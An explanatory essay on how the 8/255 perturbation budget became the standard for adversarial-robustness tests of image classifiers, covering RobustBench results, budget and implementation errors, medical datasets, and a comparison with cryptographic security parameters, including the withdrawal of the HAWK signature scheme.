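Other attackers face a human observer who has no original for comparison. A person trying to get past a face-recognition camera and a security guard needs a disguise that looks like an ordinary face, which may be very different from their own. Spammers can design a picture from scratch. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or put a bag on it. Gilmer and colleagues accept that subtlety can help an attacker avoid detection for longer or deny responsibility, but an attacker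 who can't make a subtle change may still succeed with a more visible one.

The tool for protecting pictures from image generators is closer to an exception. People who post their own photographs presumably want them to look unchanged, so they have a reason to keep the noise faint, though they might accept some visible noise for better protection.

Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a pixel budget covers few of the changes available to an attacker who only has to preserve content. They attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues by changing only background pixels more than two steps away from the digit's ink. People could still read the digits, but the network's accuracy fell to 0%. In a simpler attack, they drew a line across the picture at a random angle, and needed a median of six attempts to cause a mistake. A larger budget would not solve this, because one large enough to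 allow the background changes would also allow changing the picture into a different digit.

Defenders of the standard test can accept all this, because Carlini and colleagues treat robustness within the ball only as a minimum requirement. If every picture in the ball keeps its label, an attacker who must preserve content can use any of them, as well as many pictures outside the ball, so the classifier's accuracy against that attacker cannot be higher than its robust accuracy. This holds even if people can see the changes, as long as the budget is small enough to preserve labels.

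It also assumes that the attacker knows enough to find the harmful changes. A less capable attacker could submit unaltered pictures until the classifier gets one wrong, which Gilmer and colleagues call the test set attack. Adversarial training often makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Training a system to pass the minimum test can therefore make it less secure against attackers who don't use small perturbations.

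Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, disagreed with part of this argument. He pointed out that errors from small perturbations may be rare among all possible pictures but easy to find, repeatable, and often shared by many networks. Researchers should therefore weigh accuracy on ordinary pictures against accuracy under attack by estimating how often an attacker will be present. If a defence loses A percentage points on ordinary pictures and gains R points on attacked ones, it improves overall accuracy when the share of pictures that come from attackers exceeds

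$$\frac{A}{A+R}$$

This share was 7.1% for adversarial logit pairing, a defence proposed by Kannan and colleagues. The figure came from a ten-step attack, and Engstrom and colleagues later used a longer attack that removed almost all of the apparent gain.

The larger the budget, the more common attacks must be before adversarial training has a net benefit. The CIFAR-10 results of Tsipras and colleagues imply that attackers must supply more than 3.6% of the pictures at 2/255, 8.9% at 4/255 and 23.1% at 8/255. These shares assume that attackers use exactly the budget that the network was trained for, so training with a smaller budget would not help against attackers who make larger changes.

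## How RobustBench and later papers kept the numbers fixed

By 2020, anyone proposing a defence could choose among several published budgets for each dataset. That year Croce and colleagues launched RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests every classifier for a given dataset and norm at a single budget. They chose 8/255 in L∞ and 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. They relied on thresholds "established in the literature" rather than deriving their own, and described them as small enough that the true label should stay the same.

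The leaderboard therefore depends on a premise that earlier papers had mostly not tested. This premise is more doubtful for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10. The images are the same size, but CIFAR-100 has 100 classes in 20 groups of related ones, so a smaller change may be enough to make an image resemble a related class. Croce and colleagues gave no separate reason for using 8/255 on CIFAR-100.

### What a shared budget makes possible

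A stated budget makes a claim testable. Carlini and colleagues point out that without a threat model, a claim about a defence is often either impossible or trivially easy to refute. A team that claims only that its network withstands small changes can dismiss any successful attack by calling the change too large. But if any change is allowed, critics can defeat every defence by replacing the picture. A claim of 60% accuracy at 8/255 avoids both problems because a better attack within that limit can disprove it.

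A shared budget also lets people compare results across teams and years. Croce and colleagues standardised the rest of the test. They run AutoAttack on each network themselves, and they normally require a public paper and a copy of the trained network. They exclude classifiers that give random answers, solve an optimisation problem for each picture or have no usable gradients, because these features often make attacks fail without making the network much more robust. When they repeated AutoAttack on one CIFAR-10 network with four random seeds, its robust accuracy of 62.82% varied by only about 0.02 percentage points.

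These tests exposed some badly overstated results. Four CIFAR-10 entries from 2019 and 2020 label between 89% and 94% of unaltered images correctly, but none of them exceeds 1.35% under attack. The leaderboard also makes real progress easy to see:

| CIFAR-10 entry | Extra training pictures | Unaltered images | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, 2017 | None | 87.14% | 44.04% |
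| A network from 2019 | Yes | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| A network from 2020 | Yes | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| A network from 2023 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Robust accuracy rose by almost 30 points in seven years. Much of the gain came with more data and larger networks. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, 2024) describes the same pattern on ImageNet, with impressive results from larger networks. If each team had set its own budget, nobody could have separated these gains from those due to an easier test. In the experiment by Tsipras and colleagues, halving the budget from 8/255 to 4/255 raised robust accuracy by 16 points, more than half of the seven-year improvement.

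As of April 2026, 73.71% was still the top CIFAR-10 score on RobustBench, and the newest entries were from 2024. Teams can publish results without submitting them, so progress may have continued elsewhere. The best CIFAR-100 network on RobustBench is from 2023. It correctly labels 75.22% of unaltered images and 42.66% of images attacked at the same budget of 8/255.

The ranking depends on the attack as well as the budget. The network in second place on CIFAR-10 scored 75.28% under AutoAttack, which would have put it first, but an attack adapted to that network reduced its accuracy to 73.10%, and the leaderboard ranks entries by the lowest figure anyone has found. A network further down the list fell from 71.28% to 64.20% under an adapted attack. The leaderboard generally reports only these upper bounds on robust accuracy. One exception is a certified network from Zhang and colleagues, which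 has a proven accuracy of 32.24% and an accuracy under attack of 32.64%. Its robust accuracy is therefore known to within half a point, but is about 41 points below the top score.

The L2 budget of 0.5 is also an easier test than 8/255 in L∞. When Croce and colleagues compared entries in 2021, the best CIFAR-10 network in L2 had 82.32% accuracy under attack, while the best in L∞ had 66.56%. The L2 network was also slightly more accurate on unaltered images than an ordinary network, with 95.74% compared to 94.78%. Every highly robust L∞ network in the comparison had lost some accuracy on unaltered images, so the L2 results alone could mislead a reader into thinking that robustness doesn't reduce it.

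### Training for the test

Croce and colleagues say that one advantage of RobustBench over DEEPSEC is that it tests networks under the threat model used in training. This is fair to the networks, but it also helps keep 8/255 the standard budget, because teams train for the budget on the leaderboard and their choice then justifies testing at it. A method designed for another budget is still scored only at 8/255. For example, Addepalli and colleagues designed their method for 16/255, but the leaderboard ranks their best CIFAR-10 network 39th, based on its 58.04% robust accuracy at 8/255.

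A model's accuracy at its training budget can be a poor guide to its accuracy at slightly larger budgets. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, for example, lost more than half of its accuracy when the budget rose from 0.3 to 0.35. The network relied on the gap in brightness between ink and paper. The photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such gap, so there is less reason to expect as sharp a drop there.

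Bouniot, Audigier and Loesch (2021), in *Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested CIFAR-10 networks at budgets from 0 to 30/255. A network trained at 8/255 with the method of Mądry and colleagues kept 46.3% accuracy at that budget. Its accuracy averaged 49.4% over budgets up to 16/255 and 31.5% over the full range, so it averaged about 11% between 16/255 and 30/255. Accuracy can't rise as the budget grows, so the network must have kept at least that much at 16/255, twice its training budget. That is poor, but an ordinary network had already fallen to 0.02% at 8/255. Bouniot and colleagues used a ten-step attack, and AutoAttack would probably give lower numbers for the trained network.

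*SORA* describes another failure, this one within the budget. Fast adversarial training saves computation by taking only one attack step per training picture, but partway through, the network can suddenly lose its robustness, often within a single pass through the data. Its accuracy against the single-step attack rises, sometimes above its accuracy on unaltered pictures, while its accuracy against PGD drops to almost zero.

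The researchers tested one such network, trained at 8/255, with single-step changes of many sizes. It did well against steps of 6/255 but badly against steps of only 2/255. They call this "epsilon overfitting". Training had always used changes of about the same large size, so the network had learned to give the right answer at that distance but not at every smaller one.

*SORA* addresses this by varying the size of the changes, drawing a separate step for each pixel value and shrinking the steps when the network's loss curves sharply. On PathMNIST, a set of small pictures of bowel tissue, a network trained this way kept 35.54% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, compared with 0.42% for ordinary single-step training with a fixed size. A proper test at 8/255 catches the failure because the budget also allows changes of 2/255, but a test that uses the same weak attack at the same size as training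 can miss it.

Teams can also adjust the size of the training changes to get a better score at the test budget. *SORA* reports CIFAR-10 results for several maximum step sizes, all tested at 8/255 with a ten-step attack:

| Largest training step, in grey levels | Unaltered images | Attack at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 83.97% | 45.70% |
| 16 | 79.84% | 48.70% |
| 20 | 75.87% | 49.36% |

The researchers chose 16, partly because the steps then average about eight grey levels. A larger step would have raised robust accuracy by less than a point and lowered accuracy on ordinary images by four points. The best compromise could well have been different with another test budget.

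The table also shows that a model "trained at 8/255" can be trained on pictures changed by more than 8/255. At the middle setting, each training picture starts with random noise of up to eight grey levels and then receives a step of up to 16, so some values can end up 24 grey levels from the original. N-FGSM, another fast method, also doesn't keep training pictures inside the ball. For these methods, 8/255 is a strict limit only in the test, and in training it is used as a unit for setting the size of the noise and the steps.

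### Rankings that change with the budget

When defences are tested at a single budget, the choice of budget can also decide which of two looks better. Schott and colleagues had already tested two MNIST defences whose ranking reversed with small changes in budget. Redgrave and Czajka's method beat standard adversarial training only at the smallest budgets. Bouniot and colleagues found a clear reversal on CIFAR-100 between two versions of the same defence.

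Their defence adds a penalty to adversarial training when a network represents an image and its attacked version differently. A setting called σ controls how the penalty compares the two groups of representations. Both versions used the same type of network and trained at 8/255:

| Test budget | σ = 1 | σ = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 42.46% | 47.09% |
| 8/255 | 28.77% | 24.02% |

The two accuracy curves cross at about 5/255. A leaderboard that used 8/255 would therefore put σ = 1 ahead by almost five points, while one that used 4/255, as RobustBench does for ImageNet, would put σ = 100 ahead. Both rankings are correct, because the σ = 1 version is less accurate on small perturbations and more accurate on large ones. Accuracy at a single budget doesn't show this tradeoff.

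The various ways to report more of the accuracy curve all rely on rᵢ, the size of the smallest change to test image i that makes the network wrong. If the network is already wrong without an attack, rᵢ = 0. Robust accuracy at a budget ε is the share of images with rᵢ larger than ε, and the median rᵢ is the budget at which the curve drops to 50%.

Bouniot and colleagues proposed summarising the curve by the area under it, up to some largest budget E. If A(ε) is robust accuracy at ε, their measure is

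$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{E}\int_0^{E} A(\varepsilon)\, d\varepsilon$$

The area is also an average over images. An image counts as correct at every budget from 0 up to rᵢ, so it contributes rᵢ to the integral, or E if it survives the whole range. For N test images,

$$\text{area} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{\min(r_i, E)}{E}$$

The measure therefore rises whenever an image's smallest harmful change grows, up to a limit of E, while robust accuracy at 8/255 rises only when that change grows past 8/255.

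Suppose we test two networks on the same four images. The smallest changes that fool network A are 4, 7, 13 and 16 grey levels, and those that fool network B are 1, 9, 9 and 9.

| Measure | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Robust accuracy at 8/255 | 50% | 75% |
| Robust accuracy at 12/255 | 50% | 0% |
| Median smallest change | 10 grey levels | 9 grey levels |
| Area up to 16 grey levels | 62.5% | 43.8% |

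Network B scores higher at the standard budget because it barely passes on three images. Network A does better on every other measure here. Real networks are rarely this lopsided, but the example shows what a team can gain by training for one radius.

Each summary also leaves something out. The median doesn't change if the hardest image to attack becomes ten times harder, or if the easiest becomes easier. In the area, good performance at tiny budgets can offset poor performance at larger ones. An overall percentage at any budget also doesn't show differences between classes. Croce and colleagues found that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 varied widely by class, and that "deer" did particularly badly in L∞ but not in L2.

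The area also still requires someone to choose a largest budget. Bouniot and colleagues used two: 16 grey levels, because they considered larger changes visible, and 30, because they thought people would no longer recognise the class beyond that point. They illustrated both limits with a few example pictures but didn't test them on people. Bartoldson and colleagues later found CIFAR-10 images that people misread at 8/255, so the areas probably include changes that alter the correct label. A network could then score higher by keeping its original answer when the correct label has changed.

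The choice between 16 and 30 also affects the ranking. In one CIFAR-10 comparison of the defence's settings, σ = 100 had an area of 44.38% up to 16 grey levels, compared with 39.94% for σ = 0.1. Up to 30 grey levels, σ = 0.1 had the larger area, 28.16% compared with 27.11%. Averaging over many budgets reduces the dependence on any one of them, but the choice of endpoint is as open to dispute as the choice of 8/255.

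The same thing happens when choosing a training budget. Bouniot and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with the method of Mądry and colleagues at 4/255 and 8/255, then tested them with an attack that looks for the smallest harmful change. For changes of up to 16 grey levels, the network trained at 4/255 was slightly ahead, with an area of 52.56% to 52.05%. For changes of up to 30, the network trained at 8/255 was ahead, with 36.07% to 34.93%.

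Carlini and colleagues do not prescribe one measure for every purpose. They say that the method should follow from the reason for the test, and they list three common reasons:

- protecting a system against a real attacker,
- finding out how badly a system could fail when conditions are unpredictable,
- comparing machines with people.

A developer who promises security up to some limit needs a test at that limit. For comparing models with people, the full curve of accuracy against ε seems more useful, since people can still recognize images perturbed by more than 8/255. Carlini and colleagues also say that a suitable ε may vary significantly from task to task, which is a reason not to reuse one value across datasets.

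Computing time may partly explain why a single budget persisted. AutoAttack took 11.8 hours on one graphics processor to test a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network at one budget, so testing at ten could take days. But computing time can't be the whole explanation, because an attack that looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification gives accuracy at every budget in a single run.

The accumulated results probably matter more. By April 2026 the CIFAR-10 leaderboard listed 98 defended networks, nearly all with scores at 8/255, and a team that reported only the area under an accuracy curve would have nothing to compare its result with. Changing the budget would mean retesting every network at a value most were not trained for. Networks are also easier to rank by a single percentage than by curves, which can cross.

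### Small errors in the budget

The comparison works only if everyone applies the same limit in the same units. RobustBench marks seven of its CIFAR-10 entries and three of its CIFAR-100 entries as using 0.031 instead of 8/255. Since 8/255 is about 0.03137, a limit of 0.031 allows changes of up to about 7.9 grey levels instead of 8.

This small difference could change the rankings, because neighbouring entries are often closer together than its likely effect. In Redgrave and Czajka's results, standard adversarial training lost about 5.2 points of accuracy for every extra grey level between 4/255 and 8/255. At that rate, adding the missing tenth of a grey level would lower a score by about half a point, far more than the 0.02 points that Croce and colleagues measured between repeated runs. One marked entry scores 53.57%, just above unmarked entries at 53.51% and 53.42%, and would probably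 fall below both at the full budget.

The gap would be larger if attackers had to save their images as 8-bit files, because pixel values would then have to be whole numbers and a limit of 7.9 grey levels would allow a change of seven instead of eight. Tests such as AutoAttack avoid this by feeding unrounded values to the network.

A mistake about preprocessing can have a much bigger effect. Before training, researchers commonly subtract the average from each pixel value and divide by the standard deviation, as *SORA* does for all its datasets. If the code measures the budget after this step, a change of 8/255 to a CIFAR-10 picture, where the standard deviation is about 0.25, is only about a quarter as large on the original scale:

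$$\frac{8}{255} \times 0.25 \approx \frac{2}{255}$$

The test would then allow two grey levels while the paper reported eight. For Redgrave and Czajka's standard network, this error would inflate the score by about 30 points, slightly more than all the progress on the leaderboard since 2017. The same error in training would train a network to withstand only two grey levels. Croce and colleagues mention differences in input scaling as one obstacle to combining published networks in a single library. Their library loads each network in a common format, which gives researchers fewer chances to make this mistake.

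The opposite error is an attack that exceeds its budget. This happened in a 2024 attack on the multi-resolution self-ensemble, a defence that combines predictions from many layers of one network, using copies of the picture at several resolutions. Jie Zhang, Kristina Nikolić, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr reported that they had reduced its robust accuracy to nearly zero at 8/255, but Fort (2025) showed in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* that their code had allowed far larger changes.

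The attack ran in up to 20 rounds. In each round, the code correctly limited the change to 8/255, but it measured that change from the result of the previous round instead of from the original picture. If x₀ is the original and xₖ is the picture after round k, the code guaranteed only that

$$\|x_k - x_{k-1}\|_\infty \le \varepsilon \quad \text{for each } k, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \|x_n - x_0\|_\infty \le n\varepsilon$$

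The total change could exceed half the pixel range after 16 rounds, at which point every defence must fail, and could reach 160/255 after 20. Fort measured changes of about 15.8, 23.6 and 30.5 grey levels after the second, third and fourth rounds, and one example reached 83. Comparing the final picture with the original would have revealed the problem.

Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake in December 2024. Carlini had led the guide to testing defences, and Tramèr had led the work on labels that change within a budget, so the researchers understood the importance of the limit. Checking the altered images is the only way to tell whether the code kept to the budget that a paper states.

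Fort, who had co-designed the defence, then tested it with changes properly limited to 8/255 and reported a preliminary robust accuracy above 20% on CIFAR-100. But Fort tested a stronger version than the demonstration model Zhang's team had attacked, so the result doesn't show how much of the original drop came from the error. A better attack could still lower the new figure.

At a lecture in November 2024, Fort also raised a problem with the correct budget. The audience saw two pictures altered within 8/255 and chose from a short list of possible labels. Most people agreed with the network's new answers, seeing a road instead of a house and a mountain instead of the sea. Two selected pictures can't show how often this happens, and a short list can influence people's answers. But all four labels are CIFAR-100 classes, so the result gives some reason to doubt that a budget borrowed from CIFAR-10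 always preserves these labels.

### The same numbers on medical images

Researchers have since applied the standard budgets to medical images, which can take a specialist to label correctly. *SORA* uses 8/255 on five of its six datasets, "similar to all previous works". One of the five is PathMNIST, which has 28-by-28-pixel images in nine tissue classes. Another is a 100-class subset of ImageNet, but RobustBench uses 4/255 for ImageNet, so earlier work is less uniform than the quotation suggests.

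The exception is TissueMNIST, which contains greyscale pictures of kidney cells in eight classes. The researchers lowered the budget to 3/255 for this dataset to keep changes imperceptible and avoid accidentally altering the true label. These reasons are sensible, but the researchers cited no test with people favouring 3/255 over 2/255 or 5/255.

The paper didn't apply the same caution to PathMNIST, which kept the full 8/255. Yet it describes both medical datasets as having finer textures and shorter distances between classes than CIFAR-10, and shorter distances are a reason to worry about labels on PathMNIST too. PathMNIST's images are in colour, but the paper doesn't explain why colour would make a larger change safe.

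*Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* used a different budget, 4/255, for the same tissue pictures (PathMNIST) and four other medical datasets, citing the RobustBench paper for that value. RobustBench uses 4/255 only for ImageNet. The medical pictures were 32 by 32 pixels, the size of CIFAR-10 images, so the same source could have supported 8/255 just as well.

In this study, the budget set the difficulty of the test and also defined what the researchers were studying. They call a pattern in an image "nonrobust" if it helps a network predict the label but an attacker can make it indicate another class within the budget. A pattern that an attacker can reverse with a change of 6/255 but not 4/255 is robust at the smaller budget and nonrobust at the larger one.

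To test whether nonrobust patterns were useful, the researchers altered each training picture by at most 4/255 so that a network assigned it a randomly chosen class, then relabelled the picture with that class. The patterns changed by the attack were supposed to be the only reliable connection between the altered pictures and their new labels. A second network trained on these pictures reached 59.24% balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, on unaltered PathMNIST pictures with their correct labels, compared with 11% for guessing.

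That interpretation requires the altered pictures to keep their original appearance. The paper says a trained radiologist would see them as unchanged but mislabelled, but it doesn't report testing this with one. If some changes had made one tissue look like another to a specialist, the second network could also have learned from ordinary visible features. Such changes are less likely at 4/255 than at 8/255, which is a reason to prefer the smaller budget for this experiment.

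The researchers repeated their experiments at 8/255 to check whether their conclusions depended on using 4/255. Adversarially trained networks were slightly less accurate on ordinary pictures at the larger budget. Networks trained only on nonrobust patterns improved a little on some datasets and got worse on others, but still did much better than guessing. These results show that the main findings weren't specific to 4/255, but they don't show that either budget preserves labels.

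The choice of budget could matter in a clinic, because adversarial training changes how a network performs even when nobody attacks it. At 4/255, it reduced balanced accuracy on ordinary PathMNIST images from 88.55% to 76.08%, but raised accuracy on images with blur, noise and similar faults from 24.89% to 45.78%. On retinal scans with such faults, accuracy rose from 27.72% to 60.90%. A hospital with consistently good images might reject that trade-off, while one with varied equipment might accept it. Neither would have much reason to base its training budget on the standard for photographs of animals and vehicles.

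PathMNIST has no agreed budget, and the two papers used different ones. Under AutoAttack, the study of nonrobust patterns reported 57.45% accuracy at 4/255, and *SORA* reported 35.54% at 8/255. The papers also used different networks, slightly different image sizes and different measures of accuracy, so these figures don't show how much of the 22-point gap comes from the budget and how much from the training method.

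## Comparison with a cryptographic security parameter

Cryptographers also agree on numbers and use them for years, such as a key length of 128 bits, but they can state what such a number is meant to achieve. A security parameter, usually written n, sets how long a system's keys are. Users must be able to encrypt, sign or check messages in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. An attacker limited to such running times must have only a negligible chance of success, p(n), which means:

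$$\text{for every } c > 0 \text{ there is an } N \text{ such that } p(n) < \frac{1}{n^{c}} \text{ for all } n > N$$

A chance of 2^−n is negligible because, as n grows, it eventually falls below 1/n, 1/n² and every other inverse power of n, while a constant chance of one in four does not. For example, 2^−n is the chance of guessing a random n-bit key in one try. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so the attacker's work, but adds very little work for someone who already has the key.

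This definition describes only what happens as n grows, so choosing a key length requires a more concrete definition. Cryptographers call an encryption scheme (t, p)-secure if no attacker who computes for t steps gains an advantage of more than p over guessing. If t is 2^120 and p is 2^−40, an attacker who had performed 2^60 steps every second since the Big Bang would still have an advantage of less than one in a trillion.

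### How NIST justifies and revises key lengths

In its guidance, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) measures security strength in bits. A system has 128 bits of strength if the best known attack takes about 2^128 operations. The key often has to be longer than 128 bits to reach that strength. RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers, needs a 3,072-bit key because factoring the number is much faster than trying every key. Elliptic-curve systems need a 256-bit key because the best general attack takes about 2^128 steps, the square root of 2^256.

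NIST raises the required strength as computers get faster and attacks improve. Its first encryption standard, DES, had 56-bit keys. In 1998 a machine that cost less than $250,000 found a DES key in 56 hours, and NIST withdrew the standard in 2005. NIST stopped accepting 80 bits of strength for new signatures after 2013, and the 2020 edition of its guidance accepts 112 bits only through 2030. People can disagree with these dates, but they can check the reasoning, which starts from how much computation the best known attack needs and allows for computing to get cheaper.

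### HAWK, withdrawn at 2^108

HAWK is a digital signature scheme, in which the holder of a secret key signs messages and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. Its designers wanted it to be fast, compact and resistant to attacks by quantum computers. They submitted it to a NIST standardisation process in 2023, and it reached the third round in May 2026. A message in the thread *Announcement of the 3rd Round Onramp Candidates* (2026) quotes NIST's view that HAWK still needed "a more complete understanding" of its relatively new security assumptions.

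In June the AI company Anthropic sent the designers a better attack. One of its researchers and its model Claude Mythos Preview had found it in about 60 hours (Anthropic, *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, 2026). HAWK's secret key disguises a regular grid of points in a space of many dimensions. The attack recovers the key by finding a symmetry of the disguised grid that nobody had exploited. *HAWK-n Key Recovery Reduces to SVP in Dimension n/2 + 1* (Straznickas and Weis, 2026) shows that the attacker then has to solve a standard grid problem in only about n/2 dimensions, where n is 512 or 1,024 in the proposed versions.

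The table combines their estimates with sizes and speeds from *Hawk*, the designers' website. The last row gives NIST's estimate of the work needed to break AES, the standard cipher, at the strength each version was meant to match.

| | HAWK-512 | HAWK-1024 |
|---|---|---|
| Public key | 1,024 bytes | 2,440 bytes |
| Signature | 555 bytes | 1,221 bytes |
| Processor cycles to sign | 85,372 | 180,816 |
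| Best published attack before July 2026 | 2^150 gates | 2^288 gates |
| Best attack afterwards | 2^108 gates | 2^182 gates |
| Strength to match | 2^143 gates | 2^272 gates |

The first four rows show how a security parameter should work. Doubling n roughly doubled signature size and signing time, but it multiplied the attacker's work by 2^138. The new attack lowered that factor, though doubling n still multiplies the work by 2^74.

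Accounts of how much the attack weakened HAWK differ slightly. Anthropic wrote that it effectively cut HAWK's key strength in half, and the cryptography blog post *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) reports that the number of bits of security roughly halved. Straznickas and Weis estimate that the exponent falls by 28% for HAWK-512 and 37% for HAWK-1024. The block size, which is the dimension of the attack's hardest step, is the number that roughly halved.

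By any of these measures, both versions fell short of their targets, and the designers withdrew HAWK on 29 July, a day after Anthropic published the attack. HAWK-1024 would still exceed the lower target of 2^143, but the designers concluded that doubling the parameters made HAWK uncompetitive with other schemes of its type. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026), Léo Ducas, one of the designers, says HAWK was not completely broken but that the team went "one step too far" in pursuing efficiency.

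HAWK-512's designers gave it up because it no longer had the strength they had promised, although it was still far beyond any real attacker's reach. A machine performing 2^60 gate operations per second, about a billion billion, would need around nine million years to perform 2^108 of them.

The episode also shows that the numbers in cryptography are estimates. According to *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026), a set of lecture slides, HAWK's parameters came from experiments with known attack algorithms, and its designers had to revise one of its security assumptions. Other schemes have had similar corrections. Le, Bros and colleagues (2026), in *Round 2 (Additional Signatures) OFFICIAL COMMENT*, reduced the estimated strength of one version of the signature scheme SNOVA from 310 bits to about 181. A security parameter therefore comes with a prediction of how much computation an attack needs, and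 a better attack can prove that prediction wrong.

### Where the perturbation budget differs

A perturbation budget limits what an attacker may submit, while a security parameter is meant to make an attack require too much computation to carry out. Someone forging a HAWK signature may submit any string of bits. Every message has a valid signature, so a successful forgery always exists, and security depends on how hard it is to find. Under robust accuracy, an image counts as a failure if a harmful change exists within the budget, even if nobody could ever find it. This is a stricter requirement than cryptographers impose, but it covers only a small set of inputs.

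The perturbation budget is more like the number of errors that an error-correcting code can correct than like a security parameter. Such codes protect messages from noise. Suppose a sender transmits 00000 for "no" and 11111 for "yes". The two codewords differ in five places, so the receiver can correct up to two flipped bits by choosing the nearer codeword. In general, a code whose words differ in at least d places can correct any number of errors below d/2. Yang and colleagues applied the same half-distance rule to images of different classes, with pixel changes in place of flipped bits. But a code's designer can increase d by using longer codewords, whereas nobody can increase the distance between images of cats and images of dogs.

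For the same reason, the developer of a classifier can't get more security just by raising ε. A larger n makes a cryptographic system harder to attack, while a larger ε in a test gives the attacker more freedom against the same network. The developer can train for a larger budget, but this lowers accuracy on ordinary images, and eventually the allowed changes alter the correct label, as they did for some MNIST digits at 0.3 and many more at 0.4. HAWK's designers could at least have restored its strength with larger keys, though this would have made it less efficient.

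The two fields also have very different standards for success. The best CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench has 73.71% robust accuracy at 8/255, so an attacker can make it fail on about one image in four. If the attacker can pick from ten random photographs, the chance that at least one of them will work is

$$1 - 0.7371^{10} \approx 95\%$$

A cryptographer would call such a system broken. That judgement is fair if someone relies on the network for security, because an attacker can choose which photograph to use and repeat an attack that works. It is too harsh if the aim is to measure progress in image recognition, since people also misread some of the altered pictures.

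These attacks also use very little computation, and the perturbation budget doesn't specify how much. AutoAttack takes about four seconds per image to test a mid-sized CIFAR-10 network on one graphics processor. The resulting score doesn't show how many more images would fail with a thousand times as much computation or a better attack.

A robustness claim in the (t, p) form would need the perturbation budget as a third number. The claim would be that no attacker who changes each pixel by at most 8/255 and computes for t steps succeeds on more than a share p of the images. For the leading network, p would be about 26%, but nobody has established this for any useful value of t, because AutoAttack only shows that an attacker can succeed on at least that share. A certified network has a stronger guarantee because its proof covers attackers with unlimited computing power, which practical encryption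 and signature schemes can't offer. But its p is much larger, about 68% for the certified CIFAR-10 network from Zhang and colleagues.

When cryptanalysts find a way to break a scheme with less computation, its designers have to enlarge the keys or withdraw the scheme. RobustBench responds to a better attack on a classifier by lowering the network's score and keeping the budget at 8/255. This makes sense, because the attack shows only that the network is weaker than people had thought. Evidence that people read the altered pictures differently would be a reason to change the budget. Bartoldson and colleagues published such evidence for 8/255 in 2024, but the CIFAR-10 leaderboard kept the same value.

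### The case for the analogy

Mądry and colleagues compared their attacker with the one cryptographers assume. They had run PGD from 100,000 random starting points in the ball around each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, but the network's loss was very similar at all of them. From this they conjectured that no "first-order" attack, one that uses only gradients of the loss, would do much better than PGD. If so, a network that withstands PGD would withstand this whole class of attacks.

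"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" compares an attacker limited to using gradients with the "polynomially bounded adversary" in cryptography, who can solve only problems that take polynomial time. The paper limits the attacker to gradients rather than limiting running time because researchers knew too little about the computational difficulty of many machine-learning problems. It adds that practitioners solve most optimisation problems in machine learning with gradients, so this class includes the methods attackers were most likely to use.

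The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own networks at the budgets used in training. Their CIFAR-10 network had 45.8% accuracy under 20 steps of PGD in 2017, and RobustBench lists it at 44.04% after years of research into better attacks. The conjecture therefore had some of the value of a good hardness assumption in cryptography, because others could test it and it mostly survived.

A limit on running time covers every method that fits within it, including methods nobody has invented yet. The attack on HAWK used a symmetry that earlier attacks had missed, and it still counted against the scheme. A limit to gradient-based attacks, however, excludes some attacks that need little computation. On the MNIST network trained by Mądry and colleagues, an attack that used only the network's predictions succeeded with much smaller L2 changes than PGD needed. Mądry and colleagues had expected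 attackers without gradients to be weaker, since such attackers have less information about the network. A defence can make gradients useless to an attacker while leaving just as many harmful changes within the budget, a problem that Carlini and colleagues warn about in their guide to testing defences.

The analogy works better as a guide to how researchers should make and test claims. Stating ε in advance makes a claim precise enough to refute, just as a promise of 2^143 gates did for HAWK. Carlini and colleagues also borrow Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from 1883 that a system should stay secure even if the attacker knows everything about how it works. Cryptographers make an exception for the key, and Carlini and colleagues set two conditions for any similar secret in a defence:

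- The defender must have an efficient way to replace it if it leaks.
- An attacker who can query the system must not be able to work it out.

Random numbers drawn afresh for each image can meet both conditions. A fixed random vector added to a network's output fails the second, because an attacker can subtract the expected output from the observed one. A network's parameters meet neither condition well. Replacing them requires retraining the network, and Papernot and colleagues showed in 2016 that attackers can get much of the benefit of knowing them by training a substitute on a classifier's outputs. It was therefore right to release the networks' parameters in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 challenges.

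The guide also describes robustness as a "negative goal", since the defender must show that no attack works. It tells researchers to design new attacks against their own defence, because existing ones were built for older defences and may fail for unimportant reasons. HAWK's designers had outsiders to help them look for attacks. Ducas recalled three or four earlier attacks that came very close, and NIST's public process gave people a reason to keep trying.

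Carlini and colleagues calculate that if a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault. An attacker doesn't choose inputs at random and may find the fault quickly. This is why cryptographers and robustness researchers both test against attackers rather than relying on ordinary testing.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that a useful threat model should be precise, take attacker goals from real systems, and give neither side a practical strategy that always wins. Signature schemes easily meet the requirement about goals, because criminals have obvious reasons to forge signatures. L∞ budgets are precise and give neither side a sure win, but Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling real attacker who would have to stay within such limits.

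Cryptographers also study artificial problems of this sort, and label them as such. AES with a 128-bit key scrambles its input in ten rounds, and researchers regularly attack versions with fewer rounds to estimate its safety margin. Claude Mythos Preview improved an attack on a seven-round version. Anthropic explains that even this attack is completely impractical, since the victim would have to encrypt 2^105 messages chosen by the attacker. Testing classifiers at 8/255 also makes a hard problem easier to study, but by restricting the attacker instead of weakening the system.

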